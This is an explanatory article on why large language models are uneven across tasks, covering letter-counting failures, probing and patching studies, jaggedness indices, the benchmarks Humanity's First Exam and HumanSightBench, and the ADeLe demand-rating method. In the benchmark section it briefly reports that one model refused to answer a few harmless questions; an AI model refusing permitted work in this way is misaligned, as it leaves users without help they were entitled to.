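# Why we cannot yet explain why large AI models are better at some tasks than others

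## What uneven skill is and what would explain it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have very uneven skills. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that he found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

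The same month, researchers at Google published a test of elementary tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong. The visual questions come in sets of four close variants. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, had only a 62.4% chance of answering every variant in a set correctly four times.

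A model's capability profile is its performance across many tasks. Jaggedness is the distance between that profile and the human one. For example, people who can follow a proof in number theory can also count mugs, but a model that can do the first may fail at the second. Nobody can derive a model's profile from how its makers built it. The makers can inspect every number inside the model, but they have no theory for predicting from those numbers which tasks it will do well. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems give certain outputs, or why some of them do so well on new data.

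### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual method of choosing them, byte-pair encoding, which builds a fixed vocabulary from the chunks of text that occur most often in a large body of text. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, such as what the word "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The numbers that determine what each layer does are called parameters, or weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

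Pretraining sets most of those numbers. The model predicts the next token over a very large amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Loss measures how bad the predictions are. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. Pretraining lowers the average loss. It has no separate target for counting or for proving theorems, so any skill the model gains at either is a by-product. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during pretraining, and researchers can test these to see when a skill appeared.

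Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Part of it is further training in prediction, using examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A proof that a computer can check is easy to score.

Researchers who study the finished model look for features, which are patterns in its internal activity that stand for something, such as a concept or a quantity. A model appears to have many more features than a layer has numbers to hold them, so it stores them as overlapping patterns, which is called superposition. As a result, a single number inside the model seldom has a single meaning. Researchers also look for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. They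 use two sorts of tool to find features and circuits. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from the internal activity, but it can find information that the model never uses. An intervention is a deliberate change to that activity, or to the weights, to test what a part causes. If the change alters the model's answer, the part had some effect on it.

### Three questions that look like one

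"Why is the model good at this and bad at that?" can mean several things. We may want to know why the same model does task A better than task B, why a larger model can do a task that a smaller one cannot, or why a skill appears at one point in training and not much earlier or later. People often confuse the last two questions because researchers use the word "emergence" for an abrupt gain either with model size or during training.

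An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. Claude's size may help explain why it can contribute to a proof when small models cannot, but size cannot explain why a given model is better at proofs than at mugs, since the model has the same parameters for both. Larger models also don't do better on every task. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked seven models about the letters in words. Mistral-7B, with about seven billion parameters, counted a given letter correctly 72% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, did so 62% of the time. Llama was better at locating the first occurrence of a letter, with 34% correct against Mistral's 21%. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate average loss to model size and training data, do not by themselves predict such a result.

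### What counts as an explanation

Uneven skill can have a behavioural, historical or mechanistic explanation. A behavioural explanation relates success and failure to measurable properties of the tasks, such as length or number of steps, without examining the inside of the model. A historical explanation relates them to which text the model was trained on, how often a task occurred in it, and what post-training rewarded. A mechanistic explanation describes the computation inside the finished model that produces the right or wrong answer. All three can be true of a single mistake, much as a doctor can explain a limp by the patient's gait, an old accident or the state of the knee.

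Whichever kind it is, an explanation of uneven skill should be contrastive, meaning that it identifies a difference between the task the model does well and the task it does badly. "The model only predicts text" does not identify one, because it is equally true of the proof and the mugs. The explanation should also predict cases that nobody has tried yet and specify what change to the question, the training or the internals would alter the result. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) sets a similar standard for research on letter counting, which is to find the factors that predict errors under controlled conditions and the interventions that change them.

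### The letters in "strawberry"

Letter counting is a good test of these standards because both the failure and its usual explanation are well known. For a long time, language models confidently answered two when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The standard explanation is tokenization, which means that the model receives the word as a few chunks, such as "st", "raw" and "berry", rather than as ten separate letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives this explanation and supports it with a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o counted the r's in 7,790 English words and got a significant share of them wrong.

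Tokenization certainly makes the task less direct, but it does not make it impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* includes a short proof. When tokens *z*₁ to *z*ₙ join up to form a word, the number of r's in the word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens:

#r(word) = #r(*z*₁) + #r(*z*₂) + … + #r(*z*ₙ)

For "strawberry" that is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) also reports a model that spelled the word out as S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and still answered two. This is a single transcript, but the tokenization account would lead us to expect the right answer once the word had been spelled out.

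Uzan and Pinter supply the behavioural explanation. They drew 175,000 strings from a body of text, asked the models questions about them, and calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with various properties of the word. The number of tokens in a word hardly affected counting, with an average correlation of −0.05, although it should matter if tokenization were the main difficulty. The correlation was −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the true count, so the models did worse on longer words and on letters that occurred more often in them. Locating a letter was harder than counting it, and tokenization did matter for that task. Accuracy at finding a letter's first occurrence fell as the token that contained it grew longer, with a correlation of −0.23.

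This is contrastive, and it predicts new cases to some extent. Models should have more trouble counting the s's in "mississippi" than the l in "apple". But the correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between right and wrong answers. The correlations also don't explain why a higher count should be harder. The models are from 2025 or earlier.

Training history is another possible explanation. People seldom write down how many r's a word contains, so pretraining text presumably offers few worked examples. Post-training may then have added one famous example, the number of r's in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models answered this question correctly but still made mistakes on slight variants. Google's Gemini, for example, failed when the word was misspelled with an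 extra r and the question included a confusing parenthesis. The paper offers screenshots as evidence that companies had trained their models on the question itself. If they had, training history would explain why models can answer the famous question but fail on close variants, which tokenization does not explain. It would also predict the same pattern for other famous puzzles. The evidence is weak because a few screenshots are not a controlled test, and outsiders cannot search these models' training data. Even a full record of the data would not show what a model computes when it gets a variant wrong.

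Evidence about the mechanism has to come from smaller models whose weights are public. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters. They gave the models 10,000 counting prompts, with correct answers split equally among one, two and three, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained probes on the activity at the last token of each word. On words not used to train them, the probes identified the correct count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly.

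So a probe could find the information. To see what happened to it, Datta and colleagues converted the activity at each layer into the answer the model would have given had it stopped there. The last layers shifted probability from the correct count to a default answer, which was always "1" in the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, the final layer's attention reduced the probability of the right answer by about 9%, and its MLP reduced it by another 8%.

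They also ran an intervention known as activation patching. One prompt asks for the number of a's in "apple" and another for the number in "ada". The researchers copied a piece of internal activity from the first run into the second and measured how far the preference for the first answer came back:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for the right answer to the clean prompt over the competing answers. "Corrupted" refers to the unpatched second run. A value of 1 means the copied part restores the whole preference, and a negative value means it pushes the model away from the right answer. No single attention component turned out to carry the count to the place where the model forms its answer. One component in Qwen's final layer had a negative value, which is consistent with the suppression.

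This is the most detailed of the explanations, but it has gaps. The probes did worse at the end of the prompt than at the end of the word, so some of the information had already faded before the last layers acted. Datta and colleagues did not test whether weakening the suppressing parts would bring out the right count. They traced only the task that the models do badly, so their work does not yet explain why the same models do better at other tasks. Measurements on the finished model also cannot settle why training produced late layers that favour "1".

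### Competence and performance

The "strawberry" findings raise an older question of whether a model that miscounts letters lacks the ability to count them or has it but fails to show it. Philosophers describe this distinction with the linguist Noam Chomsky's terms "competence" and "performance". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines competence, roughly, as the internal representations and inferences that a task calls for, and performance as what shows in behaviour. A tired person who botches a sentence still knows the grammar. Language models face different obstacles to showing competence, and the paper lists three from the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf: demands of the task beyond the ability being tested, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

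On this view, one failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. It becomes stronger evidence once it seems less likely that the model has the ability but something blocks it. Grzankowski and colleagues use "strawberry" as their example and compare the model's trouble to a limit of perception, because the model has no direct access to letters. The probing results suggest instead that, at least in small models, much of the letter information gets in and a good part of the problem arises when the model produces its answer.

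Good performance can also be misleading. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The likely explanation is that the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers. A model that gets "strawberry" right but a misspelled "strawberry" wrong may also have memorised the answer.

Any failure can be excused by saying that the model has the competence but something got in the way. This claim deserves belief only when its defender can name the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it. Even then, people can disagree about what counts as removing an obstacle. For example, when a model is asked to count the letters in a word, having it spell the word first still leaves the counting to the model. Letting it run a line of code also gives the right number, but the code does the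 counting, so the result is poor evidence about whether the model could have done it alone.

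## How uneven the best models are

Researchers noticed how uneven AI was long before they had language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get computers to play checkers as well as an adult, but could barely give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people find hard to do in their heads, with drawing a box around every cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

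Moravec argued that perception feels easy to us, although it is hard, because evolution has had far longer to improve it than to improve abstract thought. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the observation Moravec was explaining. He argues that nobody has ever tested it and that the usual examples are a biased sample. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find these uninteresting, so they mostly discuss tasks where people and computers differ. Among tasks chosen this way, those that are hard for people will tend to be easy for computers, and vice versa, even if this isn't true of tasks in general. Recent measurements of language models have a similar problem.

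The word "jagged" caught on after an experiment in 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each worked without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. About half worked on 18 tasks about inventing and marketing a shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and received clearly higher marks. The other half had to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction.

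Both sets of tasks resembled the consultants' normal work, and they couldn't easily tell which ones GPT-4 would get wrong. But the researchers had tested the tasks beforehand to make sure they fell on the intended side of the frontier. The experiment therefore shows that there is a frontier but doesn't measure how jagged it is.

Models are also uneven within a single kind of task. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, points out that a model can answer one question correctly and then confidently get a very similar one wrong after a small change in phrasing or format. A good measurement has to separate this from unevenness between kinds of task.

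### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a single number for unevenness between tasks. They first put every task on a human scale. If a model scores *x* on a task where people average *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, its normalised score is

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A score of 1 means the model is one human standard deviation better than the average person. The scores are then clipped, for example at 3 and −3, so that one skill far above human level can't outweigh the rest. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 139 and 150 for working memory on a standard intelligence test, where the human average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. A 150 is 3.33 standard deviations above average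 and would be clipped to 3.

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores *z*′ across all *N* tasks:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*′ᵢ − mean of *z*′)² ]

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of zero, so the index does not measure how good a model is.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tasks: AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, where the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so its normalised score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, for a normalised score of −1.02. These two scores give an index of 1.50. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had normalised scores of 2.29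 on AIME and 0.47 on the puzzles, and an index of 0.91, so by this measure its performance was more even.

Two tasks can't establish such a trend. With only two, the index is half the gap between them, and adding a third can reverse the result. If both models had scored −2 on a third task, the index would have risen from 1.70 to 1.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little room to improve on the mathematics test. A perfect 15 corresponds to a normalised score of 2.50, so it could gain at most 0.51 there, but up to 2.59 on the puzzles. Any large improvement was therefore bound to narrow the gap. Morris and colleagues present the figures as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later work.

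A real measurement would need many tasks and an estimate of error. *GENSTRAT* (2026) has both, although it covers only strategic games and doesn't compare models with people. It predicts how well a model should do at each game from its results at games with similar properties, and then measures how widely the actual results scatter around the predictions. Some of that scatter is luck, because a model plays a limited number of matches, so the formula subtracts the sampling error:

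*J* = √max(0, variance of the prediction errors − average squared sampling error)

Without this subtraction, a perfectly even model would look uneven if researchers tested it too little. Resampling the games 500 times gives a 95% confidence interval for each model.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, the benchmark with the coffee mugs, measures both kinds of unevenness. Kelly and colleagues began with elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They sorted these into 23 abilities, such as counting objects or reordering a string, and wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if it was simple, solvable without expertise and surprising for a model to fail, and if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each question with different names, order or layout but the same logic, and again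 kept only those that some model had failed.

Four people tried each original question using only a notepad or pen and paper. Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of the four solved, removed more after checking for ambiguity, and cut each family to four prompts. This left 544 prompts in 136 families, 79 of which use pictures. On the original questions in these families, people were right 90.8% of the time.

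The scores are a poor measure of how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers threw out questions that all their test models answered correctly. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final evaluation came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so those models' mistakes did not influence which questions were chosen. But newer models may share weaknesses with older ones.

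The results also don't show that people are more reliable than the models. The twelve best models all beat the human figure of 90.8% on a single try, and nobody measured how often one person would get every prompt in a family right several times in a row.

The models had to do exactly that. Each one answered every prompt six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated two scores from the number of correct answers, *c*:

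pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four answers is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. Suppose a model gets five of its six answers right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six. All 15 include at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 1. Only five leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 1/3.

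The main score, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 values of the four prompts in a family, so a single mistake in a family's 24 answers cuts its score from 1 to 1/3. The table shows six of the 18 models at their highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Right on one try | Family pass^4, all | Family pass^4, mathematical and algorithmic | Family pass^4, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
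| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

Every model in the table did worse on vision, but by very different amounts. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored ten points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the mathematical and algorithmic families and over 14 points lower on vision. Some of the differences are unrelated to skill. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a few harmless questions, and its overall score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct.

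### Failing one question and passing its twin

If a model miscounts the mugs because it can't count objects in pictures, it should fail the other prompts in the same family too. Kelly and colleagues tested this with the intraclass correlation. A value of 1 would mean that prompts in a family always have the same result, and 0 that their results are no more alike than those of prompts from different families. For the twelve best models it was between 0.09 and 0.20, so failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had an average pass^4 of 93.8% on single prompts. If its failures had been unrelated, its family score would have been 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual score was only slightly higher, at 80.5%. When one of these models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one prompt, and it answered the other three correctly all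 six times.

Different models tended to fail the same prompt in a family, though. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for 61% of the wrong answers on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 tries at that prompt, and 11 on the other three prompts combined.

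These results count against explaining a failure as the lack of a broad skill, such as object counting, or as a random slip. Something about the particular picture or wording must make a question hard for many models. One candidate is overlap, since 16% of the failures involved an object that was partly hidden or drawn over, such as a key in a bunch. A narrower skill, such as telling overlapping objects apart, could still explain the failures if it predicted which new pictures would cause trouble. However, *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that for a large system, we rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires or whether the system computes and uses them.

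A flawed prompt could produce the same pattern, because many models would be marked wrong if the picture was ambiguous or the answer key was incorrect. Such flaws probably explain few of the cases. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that were marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, because they get at least one answer right in nearly every family. This is weak evidence. Family pass@4 allows a model 16 tries, and a model that guessed among four possible answers would be right at least once 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁶). A model often gets three prompts right in all 18 tries and fails only the fourth, which is much better evidence because guessing could not produce that pattern.

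### What people and models find hard

People and models had trouble with different categories. People did worst on the mathematical and algorithmic questions, with 76% correct, and best on vision, with 84%. The models' accuracy ranged from 98% on the mathematical and algorithmic questions to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the Spearman correlation between human and model accuracy, which compares only how the categories rank, was −0.64. A value of −1 would mean the rankings were exactly reversed. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest areas.

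The choice of questions may have produced part of this pattern, which looks like Moravec's paradox. Every question had to be one that at least one model got wrong. Models are good at logical deduction, so a deduction question that a model gets wrong is likely to be tricky, and tricky questions are hard for people too. But a model may miscount the objects in a simple picture that people find easy. Selecting questions this way could therefore create a negative correlation between human and model difficulty even if the two were unrelated across tasks in general, which is Narayanan's objection applied here.

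Many of the human errors also came from lapses of attention rather than missing skills. In one case, three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

### The effect of more reasoning

Current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much effort a model puts into it. Researchers can vary this setting to test whether a failure comes from too little computation. Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 6,616 tokens of reasoning per prompt at high effort and 29 at low effort. The reduction lowered its family pass^4 by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic items (from 97.5% to 55.1%), but by only 3.1 points on vision items (from 69.9% to 66.8%).

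The score exaggerates the first of these drops, since all 16 answers have to be right. If mistakes were independent, 97.5% would correspond to 99.8% accuracy on each try and 55.1% to about 96%. But the contrast with vision is still large. The model has the same weights at both settings and nearly always succeeds at high effort, so its extra failures at low effort show a limit on performance rather than competence. It needs more steps to use the skill reliably.

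More reasoning does not fix whatever goes wrong with the pictures. Perhaps the model loses a detail when it first processes the image and can't recover it by generating more text. The scores are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

Only some other models behave like Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra showed a similar pattern, losing 41.1 points on mathematical and algorithmic items at low effort and 6.5 on vision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 41.4 and 19.8, so reasoning also helped it considerably with vision. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed on either. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored higher on vision at low effort, with 62.1% against 47.9%, although there are only 51 vision families and the uncertainty is large. The "low" setting also differs between models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen still wrote about 600 tokens per prompt at that setting. Averaged over all 18 models, extra effort added 26.0 points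 for reordering and editing strings, but only 1.9 for counting objects.

Kelly and colleagues had a model label the cause of one failed response for each prompt that a tested model got wrong. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly to misjudged positions or directions and to miscounting. More than half of the counting errors were close to the correct number. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked the altered detail, as Gemini did with the misspelled "strawberry". In 132 cases, a model, usually a small one, made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, it worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

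### Finer visual abilities

"Vision" covers many abilities. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 21 and tests them with 2,876 questions about pictures. Each question had to be clear, have one answer that the picture alone could justify, and be impossible to answer from the text. Three people who had not seen any model's answers also had to answer it correctly within 60 seconds. Su and colleagues then removed questions that models already answered well, but they do not report which models or what cutoff they used.

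They gave eight models three tries at each question and counted it as solved if any try was right. GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%. It had solved 98.0% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* at least once in four tries, though many of those prompts contain no picture. The gap between these scores shows how much a score depends on which questions are chosen, so neither measures how well the model sees in general.

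Differences within the benchmark are more informative. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the questions about grids and 84.0% of those that involve tracing a line, but only 45.3% of those on recognising text content and 27.5% of those on counting, where no model did better. A higher overall score did not mean a higher score on every ability. Qwen-3.8-Max was slightly behind GPT-6 Astra overall but ahead of it at recognising individual characters, with 66.9% against 53.9%. Three other abilities have only ten questions each, so a single answer changes the score by ten points.

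The models also shared many failures. In a round of testing before an update to the GPT-6 Astra results, all eight models failed 461 questions (16.0%) on every try. Among counting questions, the share was 61.8%. A fault in one company's training is unlikely to explain this, because the models come from different companies. However, the selection of questions inflates the share, because removing questions that models could answer raises the proportion that none can.

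Two of the published examples show how different shared failures can be. One picture has a speech bubble shaped like an explosion, with the letters "cirto" inside. Four models read it three times each, and all twelve answers were "grito", the Spanish word for a shout. Su and colleagues suggest that the models gave a more likely word instead of the one shown. Another question asks how many rings in a picture have the same colour as a marked one. The right answer is 106, but the same four models gave totals from 16 to 171, often changing their answer from one try to the next. People probably couldn't count 106 rings in a minute, so this question may be harder than the rules allow. But the errors still need different explanations, because the models all gave the same wrong answer to the first question and inconsistent answers to the second.

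## Explaining results by abilities and task demands

To explain errors like these from behaviour alone, researchers need a way to describe what makes a question hard before they know which models will fail it. The most developed attempt is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They rate how much of each ability a question requires, estimate how much of that ability a model has, and compare the two. So far they have applied the method only to text, so it does not yet cover mistakes about pictures.

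In a preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give an example. A model has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question demands them at levels (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but only level 2 of the second, and the question demands level 4. They would therefore predict that the model fails and explain the failure by the second ability. If the question demanded only level 1 of that ability, they would predict success.

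### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 scales, each with a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three sample questions for each. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or online, and volume, which rises with the time a competent person would need. For example, ten easy additions demand no more quantitative reasoning than one, but they give more chances to make a mistake. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so a question with four options is usually rated 75%.

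A classic psychology test shows how the scales differ. Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble may require level 4 on the scale for understanding other minds but only level 0 on the scale for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same thing on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer a question at level *l*, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They leave a proper calibration to future work.

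OpenAI's GPT-4o rated all the questions. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions for each scale, with three people per question, and discussed large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. People who had not helped to develop the method might agree less.

The full set has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The preprint and the *Nature* paper report results for the same 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. A December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate.

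### Estimating a model's abilities

To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues plot how often the model succeeds at each level of the matching demand. Most questions make several demands at once, so at each level they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, they would not use a question with level 4 for logic and level 5 for medical knowledge to estimate the model's logic ability. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. A model with an ability of 4 should get about half of the level-4 questions right and more of the easier ones. The model's 18 ability scores make up its ability profile.

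For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability came out at 4.3. Repeating the 699 questions at level 5 many times would have lowered its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would have stayed the same. An ability level is meant not to depend on how many hard questions a test includes.

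Comparing ability and demand profiles can explain some puzzling results. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B is a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation, or training on the output of a larger model. Its accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 13.3% on four benchmarks that are supposed to test reasoning. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logic. A typical question in the easiest benchmark, GSM8K, demands only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logic, while the hardest, OlymMATH Hard, demands around 4 or 5. The model did slightly worse on GPQA (59.1%) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8%), although GPQA demands less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give a contrastive explanation, attributing the difference to GPQA's higher demands for scientific knowledge.

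One weakness of the ability levels is that demands tend to rise together. Ratings for abstraction, for example, correlate strongly with those for logic. The method keeps questions on which two demands tie for highest, so a single failure can lower the model's estimated level on both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's supplement that the estimates therefore depend on how the questions they collected combine demands.

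The other weakness is that there are few good questions at the top of the scale. To make the curve come down, the researchers add an artificial point with a success rate of zero at level 20, which has half of the total weight in the fit. Any ability above 5 is an extrapolation. The o1 model already answered 84.3% of all the questions correctly, so estimates for today's stronger models would depend heavily on the artificial point.

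### Model size, reasoning and distillation

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's levels on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size, and small distilled models did poorly on them. Models trained to reason step by step before answering had higher levels for quantitative and logical reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, even with seven billion parameters. The result about other minds is less certain because it is based on only about 300 questions.

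This pattern suggests why a small reasoning model might solve a logic problem but not know an obscure fact. However, the 15 models also differ in many other ways, including their training data and the companies that made them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size or reasoning.

Making models larger also seemed to have diminishing returns. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale.

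### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the demand ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each model, they trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, on each question's ratings and whether the model had answered it correctly. They gave the algorithm the 18 demand levels and unguessability, but not the question's text or the model's estimated abilities.

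They compared it with two predictors that use the text. One was a random forest trained on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the question.

The table gives two measures for each predictor. The first is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The second, in brackets, is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. All figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

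| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama's at separating successes from failures, but their probabilities were more accurate. They did clearly better on new benchmarks, where word embeddings were useless. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training on the ratings took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

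On new benchmarks, the demand ratings' lead over the fine-tuned Llama was smaller for models that reason step by step. For GPT-4o, the ratings scored 0.826 and Llama 0.740, but for o1, the strongest model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that too few questions were hard enough to challenge such models.

In a test reported in the supplement, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5, without mentioning any particular ability. A predictor that used only this rating had an AUROC of 0.729 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, it did about as well as the fine-tuned Llama, and a predictor that used the full set of 19 ratings scored only about 0.05 higher. Using just six of the 19 gave an AUROC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost as high as using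 all of them.

So most of the method's success on unfamiliar benchmarks could come from recognising which questions are hard in general. That can help someone decide whether to trust a model's answer, but it does little to explain uneven skill. Explaining that requires knowing why a model fails one question and passes another that seems just as hard.

### Abilities inferred from test scores

Psychologists have long inferred abilities from test results alone, without first rating what the questions demand. One of their methods is item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that someone with ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

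P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. An algorithm estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who got which questions right. More elaborate versions allow for guessing, or for some questions separating strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others.

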